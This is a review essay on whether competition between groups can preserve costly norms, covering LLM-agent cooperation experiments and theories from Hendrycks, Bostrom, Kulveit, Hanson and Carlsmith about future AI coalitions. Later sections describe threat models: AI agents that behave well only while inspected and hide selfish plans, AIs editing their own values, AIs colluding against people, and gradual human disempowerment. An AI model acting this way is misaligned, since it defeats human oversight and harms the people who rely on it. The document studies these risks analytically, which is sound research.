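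When everyone could learn from everyone else, people copied the approach with the better immediate results, and letting AI do the work became dominant. Dividing the population into groups could reverse this, because the benefits of the other approach then had time to appear. In repeated simulations, the reversal happened only when people learned how to use AI from their own group more than about 90% of the time. The model supports the idea that boundaries between groups can protect a practice whose benefits come late, but it does not show how AI agents would behave towards one another.

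### Instructions in place of values

Most of these experiments represent an agent's values with a few words in a prompt, and small changes of wording can have large effects. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which even replacing words with synonyms changed models' behavior. In the collective-risk game, four of the five models contributed when there was no risk and their money achieved nothing. With neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed an average of 18 units in this situation and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 19.9. When Huynh and colleagues added an opening that told each agent to care only about its own cash, these averages fell to 0.3 and 1.4.

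A short instruction could therefore remove the models' habit of being generous when there was no risk. The names of instructions can also be misleading, since a rise in the Selfish instruction does not always mean more free-riding. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues used, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated enough to maintain good welfare even in groups with no Collective strategies.

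None of the experiments changed the models themselves. Pilgrim and colleagues selected among prompts for a single model, and Willis and colleagues let users switch between finished models. Developers try to give a model lasting values through training, which adjusts the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour. The experiments can therefore show which instructions or models would spread, but not whether values from training would survive further training for profit.

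LLMs have also learned from human writing, which includes many accounts of these games. Tonini and Galke replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect", but kept the 5, 3, 1 and 0 points that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in his tournaments. A model may recognise the game from those numbers alone. When Huynh and colleagues removed their game's name and moral language, most models' average contributions hardly changed, so that wording was not the main reason the models contributed what they did. The models could still have recognised the rules, or divided the target by six. If agents behave like people in such a game, they may be imitating what people have written about it, so the resemblance is weak evidence that selection between groups shaped human behaviour.

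Results can also change with the model and the rules. Tonini and Galke cite a finding that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single prisoner's dilemmas, nearly twice the human rate. In *CoopEval*, more recent models consistently defected in dilemmas they played only once. Binding contracts and mediators that could decide for the players restored cooperation most effectively. Repetition also seems to help. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

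The effect of punishment depends on what agents know about it. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents chose between cheap and expensive meals and imitated each other's strategies. Defectors took over by the second iteration when the set-up gave no explicit values for punishment. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents proposed norms in ordinary language and voted on which one to adopt. A good norm in such a society may have come from the norms the model generated rather than from competition between groups, much as the fishers at Alanya worked out their rules without a rival group.

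Most of the runs were also short. Ten generations of the donor game or 25 rounds of the arithmetic market may show only the beginning of a process. In the earlier example of two groups, the overall share of cooperators rose for three generations before it began to fall towards zero. Simulations with stored strategies can run for much longer, as those by Willis and colleagues did, but their agents cannot invent new strategies during the run.

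*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes a longer experiment in which 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with others in a network. Their prompts, in English, French or Hindi, kept evolving for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in all three languages and every type of network, although its stability varied. In the donor game, where agents never met the same partner twice, cooperation among GPT-4o agents had declined. Repeated play may explain the difference, since it lets an agent respond directly to a partner's defection, but the two experiments also used different prompts and selection methods.

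## Whether competition between groups would protect constraints among future AI agents

In the experiments on AI agents, researchers decided which agents survived and what they passed on. Future agents may compete within companies, armies or their own coalitions without anyone setting those rules. Some will have constraints, such as a refusal to lie or to harm the innocent. Competition between coalitions could preserve such constraints only if the coalitions differed in their constraints, passed on their values faithfully and benefited from the constraints. Nobody has yet observed such competition between AI coalitions outside the laboratory, so writers mostly argue from theory and from the history of animals, firms and states.

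### Why looser constraints might win

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AI agents with weak constraints. He imagines some companies ordering their agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies order theirs only not to get caught breaking it. An agent given the looser order may seldom break the law, but it will generally do better because it has more options.

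Suppose an agent divides its money equally among 20 deals a year, and could add 40 percentage points to its return on one of them by secretly breaking the law. This would raise its overall return by 2 points. But if regulators catch one violation in four, a fine of more than four times the gain makes obeying the law more profitable on average. In that case the law protects the constraint, and competition merely stops working against it.

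Having fewer options can also be an advantage. In the medieval trade example, a merchant paid his agent 7 units a year to keep him honest, although the agent could earn only 4 elsewhere. An agent who could prove he was incapable of stealing could offer to work for 5 and take the job. People cannot prove this, but AI agents might be able to if outsiders could inspect how they work. Competition might then favour firm constraints against cheating, as long as potential partners can check for them and choose whom to deal with.

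Hendrycks accepts that selection between groups can produce altruism, but he expects it to make AI agents kind to one another and vicious towards outsiders. He compares them to chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy. In his view, a group of humans and AIs would lose to a group of AIs alone unless the humans made it stronger. His prediction that agents would favour their own group fits the evidence from human groups, which is strongest for norms that protect members. But it leaves open which constraints would survive inside the AI groups.

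### Coalitions of identical copies

In the simplest case, every coalition consists of identical copies of one agent. Members of a coalition do not differ, so no free-rider can spread among them. If some coalitions are internally honest and others are not, all the variation lies between coalitions and FST is 1. The condition for a costly norm to spread, b · FST > c, then becomes b > c.

Suppose that honesty towards other members costs each copy 1 unit and brings it 1.2 units through better coordination. Honest coalitions will then outgrow dishonest ones. If the groups were as alike as neighbouring countries, honesty would have to bring in more than 15 units to spread this way. Competition between uniform coalitions could therefore preserve internal honesty even if honesty gave them only a small advantage.

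Identical agents may still all cheat one another if each cares only about its own resources. Competition will also preserve honesty within a coalition only where that honesty helps the coalition. For example, a coalition at war might do better if its agents hid some plans from copies that the enemy could capture.

A constraint that benefits only powerless outsiders does much worse. The coalition bears the cost and gains nothing, so b is 0 and the condition fails at any FST. In the additive model, the constraint declines equally fast whether the coalitions are uniform or mixed.

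Suppose two coalitions start with equal resources, and one of them falls 2% further behind the other every year because it spares outsiders. After 100 years its rival is 7.2 times as large, and it holds about 12% of their combined resources. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the yearly loss.

| Ground lost each year | Share after 25 years | Share after 100 years | Share after 200 years |
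|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 49% | 45% | 40% |
| 2% | 38% | 12% | 2% |
| 10% | 8% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

These figures assume that restraint slows the coalition's growth every year. If the coalition instead gave up 2% of its resources once, for example by leaving a region to its inhabitants, and then grew as fast as its rival, it would keep a 49.5% share indefinitely. Competition is therefore a much greater threat to constraints that slow growth than to those that require a single sacrifice.

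A shrinking share also need not mean extinction. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguishes two ways agents can be outcompeted. Rivals may take their resources until they die out, or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. If the restrained coalition in the example grew by 1% a year, it would be 2.7 times its original size after a century, despite its 12% share.

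Bostrom was writing about what he calls eudaemonic agents, which are conscious and enjoy things like friendship, art and play, rather than about agents that refuse to lie or harm. He doubts that eudaemonic agents could stop more efficient rivals from eventually seizing what they own. Even if they could, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because their rivals would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. His doubt about seizure also applies to a coalition with moral constraints, which could keep its 12% only if defending resources were easier than taking them, or if something stopped its rival from attacking.

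### When groups no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition between groups has so far limited, though imperfectly, how much a culture could harm its own members. Following Boyd and Richerson, they reason that beliefs and practices that severely harmed a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. If AI systems can create ideas, spread them and act on them, an ideology could ruin people without weakening the group that holds it.

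Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about economies and states. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour, so companies need people as customers and workers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI improves, companies that insist on close human oversight will be at a disadvantage, and so will countries that rely on people for their defence. People could lose influence this way without any AI seizing power or disobeying an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

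Suppose a state spends 10 units on schools and later collects 15 more in taxes from educated workers. States with schools will outgrow states without them. If AI takes over most of the work and the return falls to 5 units, states that close their schools will grow faster. In the terms used earlier for human norms, people would change from members of the competing groups into outsiders who can neither retaliate nor leave. This change explains how the same competition could first protect people and later harm them, though Kulveit and colleagues do not describe the change in these terms.

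*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while states still needed human workers, competition would continue to reward states that looked after them. This is a reason to be less sure that people will stop being useful, but it does not show that competition would protect them if they did.

### Differences and inheritance

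Real coalitions may be less uniform than in the simplest case. Hendrycks expects many different agents, because armies, companies and individuals will want agents suited to their own purposes. He also argues that a group of specialists can do better than a group of identical members. But specialisation could make coalitions more like one another if each needs a similar mix of specialists, as every whaling village needs harpooners and carpenters.

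Coalitions may also get their agents from the same few developers. If coalitions differed only as much as the firms in the earlier example, whose FST was 0.04, a constraint would have to bring a coalition more than 25 units of benefit for every unit lost by following it. If all coalitions use the same model, they do not differ at all, and competition between them cannot change how common the constraint is.

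Values can also leak from one model to another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Conversations that users posted and articles that journalists wrote about Sydney became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then lead other companies' models to behave similarly. Such leaks make coalitions more alike. But companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent behaviour like Sydney's, so developers can resist at least some leaks.

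Inheritance should be more faithful among AI agents than among people, because software can make exact copies. Bostrom expects advanced agents could reduce copying errors to almost nothing, and could encrypt a design so that a random change would almost certainly destroy the copy instead of altering it. But agents that learn, add new abilities or exchange parts with others may change in ways that nobody predicted. He thinks preventing all such changes might require a completely static society, which he considers undesirable in itself.

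Small risks add up over many upgrades. If each upgrade has a 99% chance of preserving a constraint, the constraint has a 37% chance of surviving 100 upgrades. If each has a 99.9% chance, the constraint's chance of surviving rises to 90%. A coalition could improve these odds by testing each new version against an archived one and undoing any change it did not want. This testing protects the constraint only while the coalition still wants it, and a coalition that is falling behind its competitors because of the constraint has a reason to drop it.

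Hendrycks thinks this kind of pressure could eventually remove every value. He argues that if AIs can edit their own values, those that care only about their own propagation will outcompete the rest. But his argument concerns individual AIs, and selection between coalitions would complicate it. An agent that puts its own copies ahead of the coalition is a free-rider, and a coalition full of such agents should lose to one whose members serve the whole. Competition between coalitions might therefore keep agents from becoming purely selfish towards fellow members, while making the coalition ruthless towards outsiders.

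### Copying, luck and policing

AI agents may also imitate and replace one another much faster than people do. Hendrycks suggests that several generations of AI could pass within minutes, and that companies with less capable designs will copy more capable ones. Fast copying could spread a useful norm before the groups without it collapse, but it could also remove the differences between groups that selection acts on. Much depends on whether coalitions retrain agents that join from other coalitions. If they do, the coalitions stay different, as human groups do when migrants adopt local customs.

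People who copy each other's choice of AI agent may not know what strategy the agent follows. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users could tell each other which model and instruction they used and how well they had done, but not their assistant's strategy, because most users would not know it. A constraint could therefore spread unnoticed as part of a successful model, even though norms are harder to see than tools.

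A useful constraint could also disappear before anyone noticed its benefit. Suppose an honest assistant earns 5% less than a dishonest one in its first year, but 10% more afterwards because people have come to trust it. Users who compare earnings every month would abandon the honest assistant during the first year.

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, having only a few large groups hinders cooperation, partly because a single cooperator first has to take over its own group. Unlike a human group, a coalition of AI agents that updates all its members at once skips that step. But luck still matters more when there are few coalitions. Suppose that coalitions with a useful norm win 60% of their contests against coalitions without it, and that each loser adopts the winner's norms. With only two coalitions, one with the norm and one without, the norm has a 40% chance of disappearing in the first contest.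 With 50 such pairs, the chance that the norm is less common after one contest each is only about 6%.

An AI coalition should be able to police its members more easily than a human group can. It could keep complete records of what they do, inspect their workings, and replace a cheat with an earlier copy. Punishers would lose little, so the second-order free-rider problem would be less serious. Hendrycks also describes an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks the actions an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones.

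But he warns that agents may behave well only when someone is checking. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and an AI agent might similarly hide its selfish plans until it had passed inspection. Dishonesty would be even harder to spot if agents came to believe their own excuses, as people often do.

Better policing would not necessarily help outsiders, because punishment can sustain almost any rule, as in Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model. A coalition that can remove every agent who lies to a colleague can just as easily do the same to those who refuse to deceive a customer.

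### One coalition or very few

Some groups might deliberately protect values that make them less competitive. For example, a country could tax the most ruthless agents within its borders and subsidise the others. Bostrom argues that this policy would fail in the long run unless it also maximised the country's productivity, because "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level". Rivals that cared only about growth would outperform the country until it became marginal or gave up the policy. It might also give up the policy in advance if it foresaw this.

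This reverses Darwin's argument about tribes, in which competition between groups preserves a virtue that competition within each group would eliminate. Here a group protects a virtue from competition among its own members, but competition with other groups eliminates it. Both arguments can be right, because courage helps Darwin's tribe win, whereas Bostrom's country gives up growth for something else it values.

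Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. Examples include a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers or an overwhelmingly powerful AI. A singleton would have no competitors, so it could protect values that slowed its growth. His conclusion is conditional. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that unguided evolution would preserve what people value, but he does not claim to know that it wouldn't.

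The economist Robin Hanson worries instead that there is too little competition between cultures. In *Cultural Network Structure*, he argues that norms such as democracy, due process and the rules of just war came mostly from selection between groups. He thinks this process works well only if cultures vary enough, selection among them is strong enough, and neither the cultures nor their environment change too quickly for selection to keep up.

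In Hanson's account, the number of cultures matters less than how much people copy from inside their own cluster rather than from outside it. Over the last few centuries, people have come to share many norms across much larger networks, which leaves fewer separate versions for selection to act on. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his description of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures giving way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single elite world culture. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he adds that famine and war have become less common, so the remaining cultures face less pressure. Norms can then drift in directions that make a society less able to last.

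Hanson supports his argument with an analogy from biology. More of today's species descend from fragmented habitats such as rivers and coral reefs, which he takes as a sign that selection among species has mattered more than selection within them. A commenter on *Cultural Network Structure* notes that the number of species on an island rises with roughly the 0.29th power of its area. By that rule, ten small islands could hold about five times as many species as one island of the same total area, if no two shared a species. The usual explanation for this pattern does not involve group selection, so the analogy is weak evidence for Hanson's view.

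A stronger objection is that norms can change without cultures dying out. People in many places turned against slavery because they changed their minds or their laws, and most of them lived on under the new norm. But people can copy a norm only if somebody else has a different one worth copying. Critics also argue that one culture may have spread because people preferred it, as migration to rich countries suggests, and that the internet is creating new subcultures. These replies make it less likely that selection has nearly stopped, but they do not refute Hanson's point that if the whole world shares one set of norms, there is nothing to compare them with.

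Applied to AI, his argument suggests that a single dominant coalition could lose even its internal honesty. If an upgrade weakened that honesty, no honest rival would overtake the coalition or provide a model to copy. The coalition might still notice its projects failing and correct the mistake, as the fishers at Alanya did without rivals, but very slow damage would be harder to notice.

Weak selection, however, helps a constraint that protects powerless outsiders, because a coalition with no rivals can spare them without falling behind. The constraint could still disappear through cultural drift over many upgrades, and if the dominant coalition never had it, no competitor could introduce it. Hanson worries that societies will lose norms that help them survive, but stronger competition would not help preserve norms that benefit only others. He has suggested that human-level AI could solve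 cultural drift if it arrives in time. Critics answer that the obvious way for an AI culture to become better adapted would be to stop depending on people.

### Agreements and deliberate limits

Some people hope that more intelligent agents will also be more moral. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people have gradually extended moral concern from their families and tribes to other nations and races. Hendrycks replies that AIs would follow the same path only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them. Even then, concern for outsiders could slow a coalition's growth. Moral reasoning might explain how AIs acquire this concern, but it would not by itself protect it from competition.

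In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would survive competition even if developers could give AI the values they want. One reason for optimism is that an agent with good values can copy its rivals' methods. A benevolent agent and one that only wants to make paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they eventually use them.

Carlsmith thinks this reasoning may fail in several ways, including when an agent has moral constraints. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal cannot copy a rival whose success depends on doing those things. An agent that protects fragile humans has something to defend that its rival does not. His most worrying case is an agent that values expansion for its own sake, which he compares to a locust. It might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner, which would make no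 sense even to the paperclip maker.

In an ordinary arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less, so they can gain by agreeing to stop. Carlsmith argues that an agent that enjoys the race has no reason to agree. He therefore thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least against agents of this kind. He also stresses that the power to impose such limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

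He does not expect unlimited competition to remove everything worthwhile, because agents that build spaceships must be intelligent and may also be conscious or need to cooperate. But he is less hopeful about kindness to the weak, since cooperation mostly rewards kindness to those who can offer something in return. His conclusion is close to the result for coalitions of identical copies, although he reaches it without calculating selection between groups.

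Where groups can agree to practise restraint, the agreement could remove its competitive disadvantage. In the example of two coalitions, the one that spares outsiders loses share only because the other does not, so neither would fall behind if both did. A penalty that cancelled the ruthless coalition's 2% advantage would have the same effect.

Hendrycks proposes that many AIs, with human help, could form an alliance against any agent that tried to dominate, as foragers do against a bully. He calls this an AI Leviathan, and also recommends government regulation and treaties. He acknowledges that the alliance would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, and that its members might collude against people. Humans would therefore have to remain useful to the alliance, perhaps because its members could not function properly unless people were doing well. He expects evolutionary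 pressure to work against any arrangement that keeps humans useful, since AIs could eventually do things more efficiently without them.

Competition itself might also spread rules of this kind. *What is a Singleton?* describes a moral code that requires its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents have adopted the code, those who haven't are at a disadvantage. The code resembles the norms of the Kenyan herders, which protect those who share them. Favouring fellow followers is enough to make the code spread, so whether it would protect people too weak to help enforce it depends on its other rules.

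Bostrom describes another way less competitive agents might survive. If war broke out, rival alliances would look for supporters, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on good terms. Human allies often desert each other after a victory, but advanced agents might be able to make permanent commitments and prove them binding. The winners would then have to keep protecting their eudaemonic allies even after those allies stopped being useful. He considers this a wasteful and risky route to a peace that agents could reach directly by agreement.

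Agents can make such a bargain only while they have something to offer. In the example of two coalitions that start out equal, the restrained one still has 45% of their combined resources after ten years, but only a third after 35 years and 12% after a century. The outsiders it protects may have nothing to offer, in which case they depend on the coalition to insist on their protection while it is still strong.
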